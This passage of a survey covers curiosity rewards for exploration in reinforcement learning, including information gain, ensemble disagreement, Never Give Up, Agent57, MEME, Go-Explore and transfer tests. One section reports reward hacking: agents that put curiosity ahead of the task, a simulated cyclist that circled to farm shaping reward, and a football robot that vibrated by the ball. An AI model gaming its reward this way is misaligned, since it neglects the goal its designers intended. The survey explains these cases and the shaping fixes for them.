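If the agent kept only a single copy of the old model, that model could be right about one observation by luck, making the difference negative even though the agent had learned something. Hou and colleagues prove that averaging over possible old models makes the reward at least proportional to the information gain, and that the reward is zero exactly when the gain is zero. They call their reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but this lower bound doesn't rule out a larger reward for a smaller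 gain. The proof also assumes that the noise follows the same bell curve everywhere.

The method was tested in three versions of a 3D maze with 2,176 positions. One had no noise, one had a wall of random pixels, and one replaced the agent's view with a random photograph whenever it chose to do nothing. Averaged over all three, the agent reached about 1,348 positions, compared with 1,252 for the next best method. Another method did slightly better in the maze without noise.

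Rewarding learning progress takes only one extra network, but the reward can come too late to be useful. The model has to train on a place before its predictions there can improve, so the agent may get little or no reward on its first visit. The same is true of anything the model could eventually learn but hasn't started to get right. Hou and colleagues have made the approach work on images but still describe noise-robust exploration as an open problem.

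### Information gain

The agent can also be rewarded directly for changes in its beliefs. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, use the reward

curiosity reward = D_KL[p(θ | history, a_t, s_t+1) ‖ p(θ | history)]

Here θ stands for the unknown settings of the agent's world model, and s_t+1 is the state it reaches after action a_t. The expression compares the agent's beliefs about θ before and after the observation. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, multiplies each possibility's new probability by the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability, then adds up the results. For the coin with two identical sides, one possibility goes from 1/2 to 1 and the other drops to 0, so the reward is 1 × log₂(1 ÷ 1/2) = 1 bit.

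A neural network has too many possible settings for an exact calculation, so Houthooft and colleagues store two numbers for each connection in the network: a best guess, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which shows how uncertain the guess is. If an observation moves μ by 0.5 and leaves σ unchanged, that connection adds 0.5²/(2σ²) to the reward. The same change in μ therefore earns more when the guess was more certain, adding 12.5 if σ is 0.1 but only 0.125 if σ is 1.

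The researchers tested VIME on simulated control tasks with very rare rewards. In one, the agent earned a point only for driving a car out of a valley, and in another, a simulated cheetah had to run forward more than five units. Agents that explored with random movements almost never reached the goals, and agents rewarded for prediction error also did poorly. VIME reached the goals in most cases. Giving the curiosity reward too much weight made the agent put exploration ahead of the task, but a wide range of weights worked well.

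The main drawback is the amount of computation, because the agent has to estimate a change in its beliefs for every move. The agents in these tasks received at most 33 numbers as input rather than images, and Hou and colleagues describe information-gain methods as computationally demanding and hard to scale to Atari. The tasks also had no noisy television, so the results show that information gain helps with rare rewards, but they don't show how well this approximation ignores noise.

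### Disagreement between models

Pathak and colleagues (the 2019 team) train five models to predict the next state and reward the agent when their predictions differ:

curiosity reward = average of ‖f_i(x_t, a_t) − f̄(x_t, a_t)‖²

Here f_i is the prediction of model i, and f̄ is the average of all five predictions. Each model starts with different settings and trains on a different random sample of the agent's experience.

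Suppose a light is randomly on (1) or off (0), with equal probability. After enough training, all five models predict 0.5. Each is still wrong by 0.5 every time, so a reward based on squared prediction error stays at 0.25. But a reward based on the variance between the models' predictions falls to zero, because the predictions are identical. In a part of the game they haven't trained on, the models might predict 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The average is still 0.5, but the variance-based reward is 0.068.

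In a small test with images of handwritten digits, a 0 always led to another 0, while a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The prediction-error reward stayed higher for 1s than for 0s, while disagreement fell almost to zero for both. In a 3D maze like the one in the 2018 study, disagreement did about as well as prediction error when there was no television, and better when there was one. It also did better in Atari games modified to sometimes repeat the agent's previous action.

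The agent has to train five models instead of one, and it can still waste time on noise at first. If each model has seen n independent flips of the random light, the variance between their averages is about 0.25/n, which is 0.025 after 10 flips and 0.00025 after 1,000. The disagreement does disappear, but this could take much longer for a television with thousands of complicated pictures than for one light. The models might also all make the same wrong prediction about a place the agent has never visited, and then the agent would get no reward for going there.

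Hou and colleagues compared several of these rewards in Mountain Car, a simple driving task. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and returned random numbers instead of its position and speed. The table shows how much of the car's range of positions and speeds the agents covered, averaged over five runs.

| Curiosity reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
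| Prediction error with inverse-model features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |

Prediction error did almost as well as disagreement without noise, but its performance fell sharply when the researchers added noise. Learning progress lost the least, but it explored less than disagreement without noise. Its lead in the noisy version is also small compared with the spread between runs (a standard deviation of 14.6 points), and the team that invented the method ran the comparison.

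### When does information gain lead to good exploration?

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) shows that an agent could miss the most informative option even if information gain were calculated exactly and the agent were trained to maximise it perfectly. In the paper's example, a machine has an alarm that either rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. The agent's first move permanently selects one of two modes, and the agent can observe the alarm in both. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then turns off the machine's display. Play mode keeps the display on, showing random digits and colours that follow a rule the agent already knows.

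An agent loses no information by inspecting, because it could generate equally random digits itself. If it plays instead, it can never be sure of the answer while the alarm is silent, because the alarm might still ring later. Yet an agent that perfectly maximised surprise would always skip inspection, as would one that maximised a simple version of the pseudo-count reward over 64 or more steps.

A reward for information gain encourages the agent to inspect if later rewards count for less (γ below 1) or if the agent adds up its rewards over a fixed number of steps. If it adds them up forever without discounting, the total is 2 bits whatever it does, because an agent that waits long enough becomes almost certain whether the alarm will ring. The reward then gives it no reason to inspect.

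Viteri and colleagues also prove a positive result. An agent that collects strictly better evidence always gets a higher total information gain under these conditions:

1. There are finitely many possible worlds, actions and observations.
2. The agent starts by giving every possible world a probability above zero.
3. The agent adds up its rewards without discounting.

The alarm violates the first condition because the delay could be any whole number, although the result also holds for some infinite sets of worlds. Game-playing agents usually violate the third, and discounting can make them choose less information if it comes sooner. With γ = 0.99, 2 bits after 100 steps are worth only 0.73 bits now, so the agent would choose 1 bit immediately instead.

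How you measure a change in belief also matters. Suppose one option reveals four unknown bits at once, while another reveals only three of them, one at a time. Information gain is 4 bits for the first option and 3 for the second. If you instead reward the total absolute change in the probabilities of the 16 possible worlds, the first option gets 1.875 and the second gets 1 per bit, for a total of 3. The agent then chooses the second option, even though it learns less, because the changes in its beliefs add up to more.

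These results are about perfect maximisers, and Viteri and colleagues do not address how agents learn. The conditions are hard to check for a real game because nobody can list all the possible worlds.

### When exploring pays better than playing

A curiosity reward that ignores noise can still outweigh the game reward, so the agent explores instead of finishing the level. This is a form of reward hacking, in which an agent maximises an added reward and neglects the one its designer cares about.

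Rewards other than curiosity can also distract agents. Forbes and colleagues describe a simulated cyclist from 1998 that was rewarded for moving towards a goal. It learned to ride in small circles, collecting the reward each time it headed the right way, and never reached the goal. A football-playing robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate.

Designers can lower the weight of the added reward until the behaviour stops, but this also makes the reward less useful. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of added reward that leaves the best policy unchanged, now called potential-based shaping:

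F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential, Φ, assigns a number to every state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the discounted potential of s′ minus the potential of s. For the cyclist, Φ could be minus the distance to the goal. With no discounting (γ = 1), riding from 10 metres away to 9 metres earns (−9) − (−10) = 1 point and riding back loses 1 point, so riding in a full circle earns nothing overall.

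The same cancellation happens on any route. Over three moves, the added rewards sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The agent can't change Φ(s₀), because s₀ is the state it started in. If the game goes on forever and γ is below 1, the other term shrinks to zero. If the game ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. Either way, every policy gets the same total from F, so the policy that was best without F is still the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward without this form can lead to a worse policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

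Curiosity rewards don't fit the original formula because they depend on everything the agent has seen, not just on its current state. Forbes and colleagues extended the proof to potentials that depend on the agent's whole history, and they developed ways to convert curiosity rewards into this form, including Generalized Reward Matching (GRM). In effect, GRM subtracts each curiosity reward later in the episode. If the agent receives 1 point and GRM subtracts it 50 steps later with γ = 0.99, it has to subtract 1/0.99⁵⁰, or about 1.65 points, to cancel the original reward.

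The early reward can still help an agent learn, because it arrives when the agent finds something new. In two small test environments, the conversion kept agents from settling on a worse policy and sometimes sped up training.

### Testing the fix on five maps

*Minding Motivation* (Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues, 2025) tested how much curiosity rewards change an agent's behaviour on five MiniGrid maps. The agent saw only a 7-by-7 area, and the game rewarded it only for completing the task, with more for finishing sooner. The researchers chose maps that an agent could mostly learn without curiosity rewards, so that they could compare its behaviour with and without them.

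The researchers trained seven kinds of agent, ten times each on every map. One kind had no added reward. The other six had one of three added rewards, with or without GRM: a reward for reaching rarely visited states, a reward for acting unpredictably, or the reward from the Intrinsic Curiosity Module.

The effect depended heavily on the map. On a small map where the agent had to fetch a key and open a door, the ordinary agent failed in two of its ten runs. All the agents with added rewards tended to reach the maximum reward earlier, and counting visits worked fastest. On a larger version of this map, only the counting agents learned the task, in four of ten runs without GRM and six with it. But on a map with four connected rooms, where the start and the goal moved around, five of the six agents with an added reward earned less on average than the ordinary agent. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues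 think the added rewards probably distracted these agents from the goal.

To compare behaviour, the researchers counted how often each trained agent visited every square over 5,000 steps. They added up the differences between its counts and the ordinary agent's, then divided by 5,000, so 0 means identical counts and 2 means the agents had no squares in common. The scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.99. GRM should have lowered the scores if it brought behaviour closer to the ordinary agent's, but it lowered them in only 5 of 12 comparisons and raised them in the other 7.

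This doesn't contradict the proof, which is about the best possible policy, not the policy an agent has learned after limited training. The ordinary agent is an imperfect standard, because its routes were often inefficient and some of the agents that differed from it played better. The table of scores doesn't compare two ordinary agents from separate runs, so it doesn't show how much of the difference is due to chance.

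The training may also have been quite short. The paper gives the training length as 20.48 million, 10 million and 2 million frames in different places. Its listed settings, 1,000 rounds of 128 frames in 16 parallel games, come to about 2 million.

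## How far did curiosity take agents on Atari games?

DeepMind's best-known game-playing programs, AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero, had no curiosity reward. They explored mainly by looking ahead through many possible continuations before each move, giving some preference to moves they had rarely tried. AlphaZero and MuZero also added random noise to their move preferences during training, so they sometimes tried moves that looked bad.

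Other DeepMind agents did get a reward for novelty, including the pseudo-count agent (2016), Never Give Up and Agent57 (both 2020), and the agent in *BYOL-Explore* (2022). The *BYOL-Explore* agent's reward is its error in predicting its own learned description of what it will see next. Random network distillation (RND) came from OpenAI.

The search-based programs did badly in the games where curiosity should help. *Agent57* (2020) compares several agents on the standard set of 57 Atari games. MuZero had the highest mean and median scores, but it scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall. In Pitfall, the player runs through 255 connected rooms looking for treasure and loses points to hazards. Random play scores about −229, and an agent that only avoids hazards gets 0. Until 2020, no agent had averaged more than 0 in Pitfall without special help.

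### Getting out of the first rooms

Bellemare and colleagues made the first big advance in Montezuma's Revenge with pseudo-counts, at a time when most published agents averaged close to zero points. Within 50 million frames, their agent learned to travel reliably through 15 of the 24 rooms in the first level. One run was consistently scoring 6,600 points by 100 million frames.

They also added the same reward to another learning algorithm, A3C, and tried it on 60 games. A3C failed to beat random play by at least 50% in 15 games without the reward and in 10 with it. The median score rose only slightly, but scores improved significantly in at least a quarter of the games.

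RND went further. As far as Burda and colleagues knew, it was the first agent to beat the average human at Montezuma's Revenge without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. It occasionally finished the first level. *Never Give Up* (2020) lists RND's average score in the game as 10,100, compared with about 4,800 for the human benchmark. RND scored −3 in Pitfall.

Both of these rewards fade as the agent gets used to a place. Puigdomènech, Piot and colleagues (2020) explain in DeepMind's announcement of Agent57 that the agent must be able to reach unfamiliar rooms consistently by the time the first room looks familiar. Otherwise the curiosity reward runs out and the agent goes back to moving at random, with most of the game still unexplored.

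### How Never Give Up works

Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues dealt with this by giving Never Give Up a reward that starts afresh in every episode, meaning every game from start to finish. After each move, the agent takes these steps:

1. It turns the screen into a short list of numbers, using the same kind of inverse-model features as the Intrinsic Curiosity Module.
2. It searches its episodic memory, which holds the lists from earlier in the same episode, for the 10 that are closest to the new one.
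3. It adds up how similar these 10 are to the new list and turns the sum into a bonus.
4. It multiplies the bonus by a number from 1 to 5, which is higher for screens that are new over the agent's whole lifetime.
5. It stores the new list. When the episode ends, it empties the memory.

The formula for step 3 is

episodic bonus = 1 / (√(sum of similarities) + 0.001)

An exact match has a similarity of 1, so the sum works like a count of earlier visits. If the memory holds one exact match and nothing else similar, the bonus is 1/1.001, or about 1. With 4 matches it is about 0.5, and with 25 it would be about 0.2. This is the familiar 1/√N reward, except that N counts only visits in the current episode. The real agent checks only 10 neighbours, so its sum can't exceed 10 and its bonus can't fall below about 0.32.

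Similarity drops off steeply with distance:

similarity = 0.001 / (d²/d_m² + 0.001)

Here d is the distance between the two lists, and d_m² is a running average of the squared distances to the nearest neighbours. A stored screen at distance d_m has a similarity of about 0.001. If all 10 neighbours are that far away, their similarities sum to about 0.01 and the bonus is about 10. The bonus for a screen unlike any other in the episode is therefore about ten times the bonus for one the agent has seen once before.

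The lifetime multiplier in step 4 comes from RND:

multiplier = 1 + (RND error − average error) / standard deviation of the error

The agent raises any multiplier below 1 to 1 and lowers any multiplier above 5 to 5. If the average error is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.5, a screen with an error of 3 gets a multiplier of 3, which turns a bonus of 0.5 into 1.5. A very familiar screen with an error of 1 would get −1, so the agent uses 1 instead and the bonus stays at 0.5.

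This lower limit keeps the agent exploring. As the game becomes familiar, the multiplier falls towards 1, but the episodic bonus remains. Even in its millionth game, the agent still gets a reward for visiting the opening room of Montezuma's Revenge, so it always has a reason to pass through that room on the way to somewhere else.

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested Never Give Up's exploration reward in a maze where every piece of wall changed colour at random at every step. Each episode had a new maze, walking into a wall ended the episode, and there was no game reward. Never Give Up learned to follow each branch as far as it could and then backtrack, often for a few dozen steps, to a branch it hadn't tried. An RND agent learned to avoid the walls but didn't explore. A version of Never Give Up with untrained features didn't explore either. The changing colours made every screen look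 new, so these agents could collect rewards by moving back and forth between two squares. Inverse-model features should remove this kind of noise because the agent can't affect the colours.

### Thirty-two policies in one network

A curiosity reward that never fades keeps distracting the agent from scoring points, so Never Give Up learns 32 policies at once, each with its own weight β for that reward. The weights range from 0 to 0.3, and the policy with weight 0, the greedy policy, pursues only points. One network represents all 32 policies and receives the policy's number as an input, so what it learns while exploring can also help the greedy policy. The researchers ran 256 copies of each game in parallel and used the greedy policy for the reported scores.

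Each policy also has its own discount factor γ. The greedy policy uses 0.997 and the most exploratory one uses 0.99. The exploratory policies can discount future rewards more heavily because they get a curiosity reward at almost every step, while points may be hundreds of steps away.

After 35 billion frames, or about 18 years of continuous play, Never Give Up averaged 8,400 points in Pitfall. It explored an average of 46 rooms per game and crossed 14 of them before it reached any points. In Montezuma's Revenge it averaged 10,400, but so did R2D2, the DeepMind agent it builds on, when the researchers gave R2D2 a plain RND reward. The new reward helped in Pitfall but not in Montezuma's Revenge, the game that most exploration research had focused on.

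The lifetime multiplier also had opposite effects in the two games. In a simpler version with one policy, removing it cut the Montezuma's Revenge score from 8,700 to 3,000 but raised the Pitfall score from 9,400 to 15,200, though the 15,200 score varied by about 9,400 between runs. *Never Give Up* suggests three reasons. Many rooms in Pitfall look alike, so a new room may earn little reward. The on-screen timer makes old rooms look new. Agents with an RND reward also tend to keep interacting with danger, which is harmful in a game full of hazards.

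In Montezuma's Revenge, the most exploratory policy scored higher than the greedy one. To get more than 16,000 points, an agent has to reach the second level, which takes many moves that earn nothing and some that can't be undone. The greedy policy hadn't learned to connect these moves to the points that come much later.

Curiosity also lowered scores in games that award points often. In Pong, where the average human gets 14.6, the version with one policy scored −9.4 and the version with 32 policies scored 19.6. But in Breakout, the full agent scored 533, compared with 838 for R2D2 without curiosity. The full agent beat the human benchmark in 51 of the 57 games.

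### What Agent57 added

Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues built Agent57 by making two main changes to Never Give Up. They also doubled the length of the gameplay sequences the network learns from.

First, Agent57 estimates the two rewards separately. Never Give Up used one network to estimate the future total of the game reward and the weighted curiosity reward. Agent57 has one network for each, and combines them:

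value of a move = expected game reward + β × expected curiosity reward

The researchers tested this in a room of 15 by 15 squares, empty except for one coin. Touching the coin earned 1 point and ended the episode. A greedy policy should walk straight to the coin, while a very curious one should avoid it and visit all the other squares. As the weight of the curiosity reward increased, the single network had trouble learning the greedy policy, while the two networks did much better.

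The same conflict occurs in Surround, an Atari game in which the player tries to trap an opponent. Trapping the opponent scores a point but sends the player back to the start, whereas wandering keeps producing new screens. Never Give Up played Surround about as badly as a random agent, but with separate networks it played almost perfectly.

The second change is a way to choose how curious and how far-sighted the agent should be. Never Give Up spent equal time on each of its policies. In Agent57, each copy of the game has a bandit, an algorithm for choosing between options with unknown payoffs. At the start of every game, the bandit picks one of 32 pairs of β and γ. Half the time it picks at random. Otherwise, it favours pairs that have scored well in the last 160 games and pairs it has rarely tried. It ignores earlier games because the best choice changes as the agent learns.

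The bandit's only reward is the game score. If exploring stops leading to points, the bandit gradually shifts to greedier policies. In James Bond and Gravitar, for instance, Agent57 started with curious, short-sighted policies and later moved to greedier, more far-sighted ones.

γ ranges from 0.99 to 0.9999. A point 1,000 steps away is worth about 0.00004 points now when γ is 0.99, and about 0.90 points when γ is 0.9999. This matters in Skiing, where the player gets a score only at the bottom of the hill and loses five seconds for every missed gate. With a low γ, missing a gate near the top has almost no effect on the agent's estimates. R2D2 could beat the human benchmark in Skiing with γ fixed at 0.9999, but that setting made it unstable in other games. The bandit can choose 0.9999 for Skiing and lower values for other games.

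Agent57 was the first learning agent to beat the human benchmark in all 57 games. It passed the benchmark in 51 of them within 5 billion frames. Skiing took the longest, at 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play.

The human benchmark is fairly low in some of these games. In Montezuma's Revenge it is 4,753 points, while the human world record is 1.2 million. Agent57's reported scores are also its highest averages at any point in training, not its final averages. In Skiing, it scored −4,203 against a human −4,337, a lead well within the spread of 608 between runs.

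### The same result with 200 times less play

*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) kept Agent57's curiosity reward, its family of policies and its bandit, but changed how the agent learns from its experience. The new agent, MEME, beat the human benchmark in all 57 games within 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play. It needed 63 times fewer frames than Agent57 on average, ranging from 9 times fewer in Road Runner to 721 times fewer in Skiing.

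Some of the saving comes from training all of MEME's policies on every game it plays, whereas Agent57 trained only the policy that had played the game. MEME also rescales each policy's errors, so that policies with large rewards don't dominate training.

In tests on eight games, undoing MEME's change to the targets the agent learns from hurt performance more than undoing any other change. Agents like Agent57 usually calculate these targets from an older copy of their own network, which keeps training stable but makes them slower to learn from rare rewards. MEME uses the current network instead. It skips an update if the current network's estimate is already far from the older copy's and the update would push it even further away.

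MEME also went back to sharing most of the network between the two value estimates. A version with a single combined estimate did about as well. Agent57's separate networks were probably a fix for rewards of very different sizes, and they became unnecessary once MEME rescaled the errors.

Hard-exploration games were still among the last in which agents reached human level. After 200 million frames, MEME was above human level in 54 games, but it scored only 2,863 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 574 in Pitfall. Kapturowski and colleagues suggest that an agent may need to play such games a very large number of times before it produces any useful experience to learn from.

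### Going back to saved states

In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) got much higher scores in Montezuma's Revenge without any curiosity reward. They argue that earlier agents had two problems, detachment and derailment.

Detachment means losing track of a promising place. For example, an agent might use up the curiosity reward at the entrances to two corridors, then explore one of them to the end. The far end of the other corridor is still new, but no trail of rewards leads there anymore, and the agent may have forgotten the way.

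Derailment happens when an agent fails to get back to a place because it makes random moves on the way. If the route takes 100 exact moves and the agent moves randomly 5% of the time, it completes the route without a random move only 0.6% of the time. If it makes fewer random moves, it arrives more often but explores less when it gets there.

Their method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of places it has reached and repeats a simple loop:

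1. It picks a saved state from the archive, with a preference for promising ones.
2. It restores the game to exactly that state, like a player loading a saved game.
3. It plays random moves from there.
4. It shrinks each new screen to a very coarse image and treats screens with the same coarse image as one "cell".
5. It saves the state if the cell is new, or if it has found a shorter or higher-scoring route to a cell it already knows.

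Go-Explore still uses novelty to choose what goes into the archive. But it doesn't turn novelty into a reward that a policy has to learn to maximise, so there is no novelty reward that could fade before the policy learns from it.

The loop produces a list of moves rather than a policy, and the list would fail if the game behaved even slightly differently. Go-Explore therefore trains a neural network in a second phase, using the best routes from 10 runs. It uses a modified version of Salimans and Chen's method of working backwards through a demonstration, with demonstrations generated by the program instead of a person.

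Ecoffet and colleagues trained policies for 11 games that were hard to explore or that earlier agents hadn't mastered. All 11 policies beat the average human. They also beat the best earlier agent tested under the same conditions in every game except Freeway, where both got the maximum score. The policy for Montezuma's Revenge scored 43,791 on average.

Go-Explore did far better when the researchers defined the cells with information about the game. They used the room number and the player's coordinates, and in Montezuma's Revenge they also used the level and the keys. The average score rose to 1,731,645 in Montezuma's Revenge, which is above the human world record, and to 102,571 in Pitfall, where the maximum is 112,000. With this kind of help, an earlier version in *Go-Explore* (2019) had averaged 666,474 in Montezuma's Revenge and 59,494 in Pitfall.

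These scores could be due to well-chosen cells instead of the saved states. Ecoffet and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf. An agent with a count-based curiosity reward used the same cells as Go-Explore. After a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore needed for exploration, the curious agent had found only a fraction of the cells and had never completed the task. This is good evidence that returning to saved states matters, at least for tasks like this one, where the curious agent never learned to grasp the object reliably.

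The method is limited because real-world states can't be reloaded. Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that uses a trained policy to play its way back to a state. Kapturowski and colleagues also object that the method of shrinking screens is highly specific to Atari.

### Comparing the scores

The table shows average scores, except for the pseudo-count agent's score in Montezuma's Revenge, which is from its best-known run. The human benchmark is 4,753 in Montezuma's Revenge and 6,464 in Pitfall.

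| Agent | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall | Frames | Special knowledge or access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-counts | 6,600 | 0 at best | 100 million (Montezuma's Revenge) | None |
| RND, added to R2D2 | 10,400 | −0.5 | 35 billion | None |
| Never Give Up | 10,400 | 8,400 | 35 billion | None |
| Agent57 | 9,352 | 18,756 | 90 billion | None |
| MEME | 12,437 | 46,735 | 1 billion | None |
| Go-Explore | 43,791 | 6,954 | 10 billion | Saved game states |
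| Go-Explore with game information | 1,731,645 | 102,571 | – | Saved game states, room numbers, coordinates, level and keys |

Small differences in the table don't mean much. MEME's Pitfall score, for example, has a spread of about 30,000 between runs. Kapturowski and colleagues also list lower Agent57 scores of 8,666 in Montezuma's Revenge and 13,655 in Pitfall after the same 90 billion frames.

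The agents also played under different conditions. Atari games are almost completely predictable, so an agent can do well by memorising a sequence of moves. To prevent this, researchers often use "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the one the agent chose. Ecoffet and colleagues tested Go-Explore's final policies with sticky actions and objected that Agent57's tests were easier because they left them out.

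MEME's results partly address this objection for the curious agents. With sticky actions, it still beat the human benchmark in all 57 games, although it needed 505 million frames to do so. After a billion frames, its scores were lower in Montezuma's Revenge (9,429) and Pitfall (7,821), and the Pitfall runs varied by nearly 17,000 points. So Agent57's approach doesn't rely on memorised moves, although success in Pitfall is still partly luck.

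### How many games does curiosity help with?

When a new curiosity reward beats an old one, the new agent often also has a better learning algorithm and more training. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) separated these effects by using the same strong learning algorithm, Rainbow, throughout and changing only the curiosity reward. They tested the agents on Montezuma's Revenge, on the full set of seven hard-exploration games, and on easier games. They later extended the tests to the whole Atari suite in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*.

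In the 2019 tests, the newer curiosity rewards brought no significant improvement in Montezuma's Revenge or the other hard games. In the easier games they could lower the score, sometimes below what the agent got with ε-greedy exploration. This suggests that some of the progress credited to curiosity came from other parts of the agents.

*Never Give Up* includes a similar comparison with much longer training. R2D2 and Never Give Up share the same basic learning algorithm, and both trained for 35 billion frames. These are their scores in six hard-exploration games:

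| Game | R2D2, no curiosity | Never Give Up |
|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,300 | 10,400 |
| Pitfall | −3.5 | 8,400 |
| Private Eye | 32,500 | 100,000 |
| Gravitar | 13,300 | 14,100 |
| Solaris | 6,000 | 4,900 |
| Venture | 2,000 | 1,700 |

Curiosity made a very large difference in the first three games and little or none in the others. This comparison isolates the effect of curiosity less well than the one by Ali Taïga and colleagues, because Never Give Up also has 32 policies. But adding only an RND reward to R2D2 raised its Montezuma's Revenge score from 2,300 to 10,400, so the reward itself helped in at least that game. A curiosity reward may help only with very long training, or with a learning algorithm that has a memory, as R2D2 does.

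*Agent57* also reports results for a version of R2D2 that used a bandit to choose how far-sighted to be but had no curiosity reward. It beat the human benchmark in 54 of the 57 games, all except Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Private Eye, the same three in which curiosity had helped Never Give Up so much. The R2D2 version's mean and median scores over all 57 games were higher than Agent57's.

Ali Taïga and colleagues were probably too pessimistic about the hardest games but right about the rest. Curiosity got agents past the human benchmark in about three of 57 games. In the others, agents needed good learning algorithms and enough training. This fits Chen and colleagues' estimate that an agent with a popular curiosity reward has about an even chance of beating one without it.

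### Atari exploration in 2025 and 2026

The race to beat the human benchmark on Atari is over. Researchers still use the hard games, but mostly to test particular ideas on a much smaller scale.

In 2025, Hou and colleagues also tried their reward for learning progress, which had done well in noisy mazes, in Montezuma's Revenge. Their agent was scoring within 20 million steps, while RND took 50 million. Their own copy of Never Give Up hadn't scored at all after 50 million steps. But the original had trained for 35 billion frames, so we can't learn much from this test about how good the method eventually gets. The test does show that a researcher with a normal budget can't easily benefit from Never Give Up.

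Other recent tests cover only a small part of the problem. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a language model and a planner with reinforcement learning, and tests the result in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. The agent can score at most 400 points, 100 for getting the key and 300 for opening a door. The researchers supplied five facts for the agent to track, four about its location and one about whether it has the key.

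*Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) uses ten games in which points are frequent but exploration is still hard, including Ms. Pac-Man and Q*bert. It leaves out the games with the rarest points. Training lasts 10 million steps, a tiny fraction of Agent57's training.

Two other projects from 2026 are closer to Go-Explore than to Agent57. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) separates finding good routes from training a policy. A tree search guided by the agent's uncertainty finds the routes. The test games are Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Venture.

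*TopoExplore* (2026) keeps Go-Explore's archive and adds a signal from topology, the branch of mathematics that studies features such as loops and holes. For Montezuma's Revenge, it reads the level, room, keys and coordinates from the game's memory, and it recognises doors by a colour that the researchers set by hand.

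## What does a curious agent learn that carries over to new levels and tasks?

An agent that can cross a level of Super Mario Bros. may have memorised a route, picked up a skill or built a world model. A route is a list of moves that works only on that level. A skill, such as jumping over obstacles as they appear, works on other levels too. A world model, which predicts the results of actions, could also help with a task the agent has never practised, such as walking back to the start.

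The score on the training level doesn't show whether the agent has memorised a route, learned a skill or built a world model. If the agent also does well on a level it has never seen, it has a skill and not just a memorised route. To test for a world model, researchers can keep the level and change the task, or show the agent only the first screen and check its predictions of what follows. A failure is harder to interpret, because an agent that can jump well may still fail on a new level if the colours are different.

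### From one Mario level to the next

Pathak et al. (2017) trained an agent with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module on Level 1 of Super Mario Bros., with no game reward. They then ran it on Levels 2 and 3, either unchanged or after more training on the new level with curiosity alone. Other agents trained only on the new level. The table shows the average distance each agent covered. On Level 1, the original agent averaged a distance of 711.

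| Training | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only | 32 | 319 |
| Level 1, then 1.5 million iterations on the new level | 466 | 98 |
| New level only, 1.5 million iterations | 400 | 12 |
| New level only, longer (3.5 million on Level 2, 5 million on Level 3) | 456 | 42 |

The best evidence that the agent learned a skill comes from Level 3. That level has different enemies and a different layout, yet the agent from Level 1 got more than seven times as far as one that had trained on Level 3 for 5 million iterations. The skill may be quite simple, though. An agent that just runs right and jumps a lot might also make some progress, and the comparison doesn't include one.

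On Level 2, the unchanged agent made little progress. Pathak and colleagues attribute this to the difference in colours, since Levels 1 and 3 are in daylight and Level 2 is dark. After more training on Level 2, the agent reached an average distance of 466, compared with 456 for an agent without Level 1 training. That difference is too small to show an advantage, given standard errors of more than 30 on both averages. However, the agent from Level 1 got past a distance of 600 more often (43% of the time, compared with 28%).

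On Level 3, more training made the agent worse. As with the gap in Level 1, it reached a point it couldn't get past, and its curiosity reward fell almost to zero. With hardly any reward to learn from, the policy slowly deteriorated. A curious agent can therefore lose a useful skill just by continuing to train.

Burda and colleagues ran a similar test in their large-scale study, moving agents from Level 1-1 to Levels 1-2 and 1-3. Earlier training helped agents with inverse-model features on both new levels, but it helped agents with random features only on 1-2, where the colours matched those of 1-1. (Burda and colleagues call 1-3 the night level, while the 2017 paper describes Level 2 that way.) In both studies, transfer was worst where the colours changed, so part of what the agents learned was how the level looked. Two pairs of levels are very little evidence, and Burda and colleagues say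 the comparison of features needs testing on many more.

### New maps and new buildings

Pathak and colleagues also tested transfer in the 3D shooter Doom. The agent first explored one map with only a curiosity reward. It then trained on a second map with different wall textures, where it got 1 point for finding a vest about 350 steps away by the shortest route. It learned faster and reached a higher final score than a curious agent that started from scratch on the second map. An agent that had explored the first map with curiosity based on predicting raw pixels failed completely on the second.

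These results suggest that the agent learned something general about moving through corridors and rooms from curiosity-driven training. But each kind of agent had only three runs, and the curious agent without pretraining found the vest reliably in two of its three. The pretrained agent had also practiced Doom more overall.

*Remember to be Curious* (2026) gives much stronger evidence. The researchers trained an agent in 3D scans of 800 buildings, with curiosity as its only reward. During training, a separate program built a 3D reconstruction of everything the agent had seen so far. At each step, the program used the reconstruction to predict the agent's next view, and the agent got a reward if the real view differed enough from the prediction.

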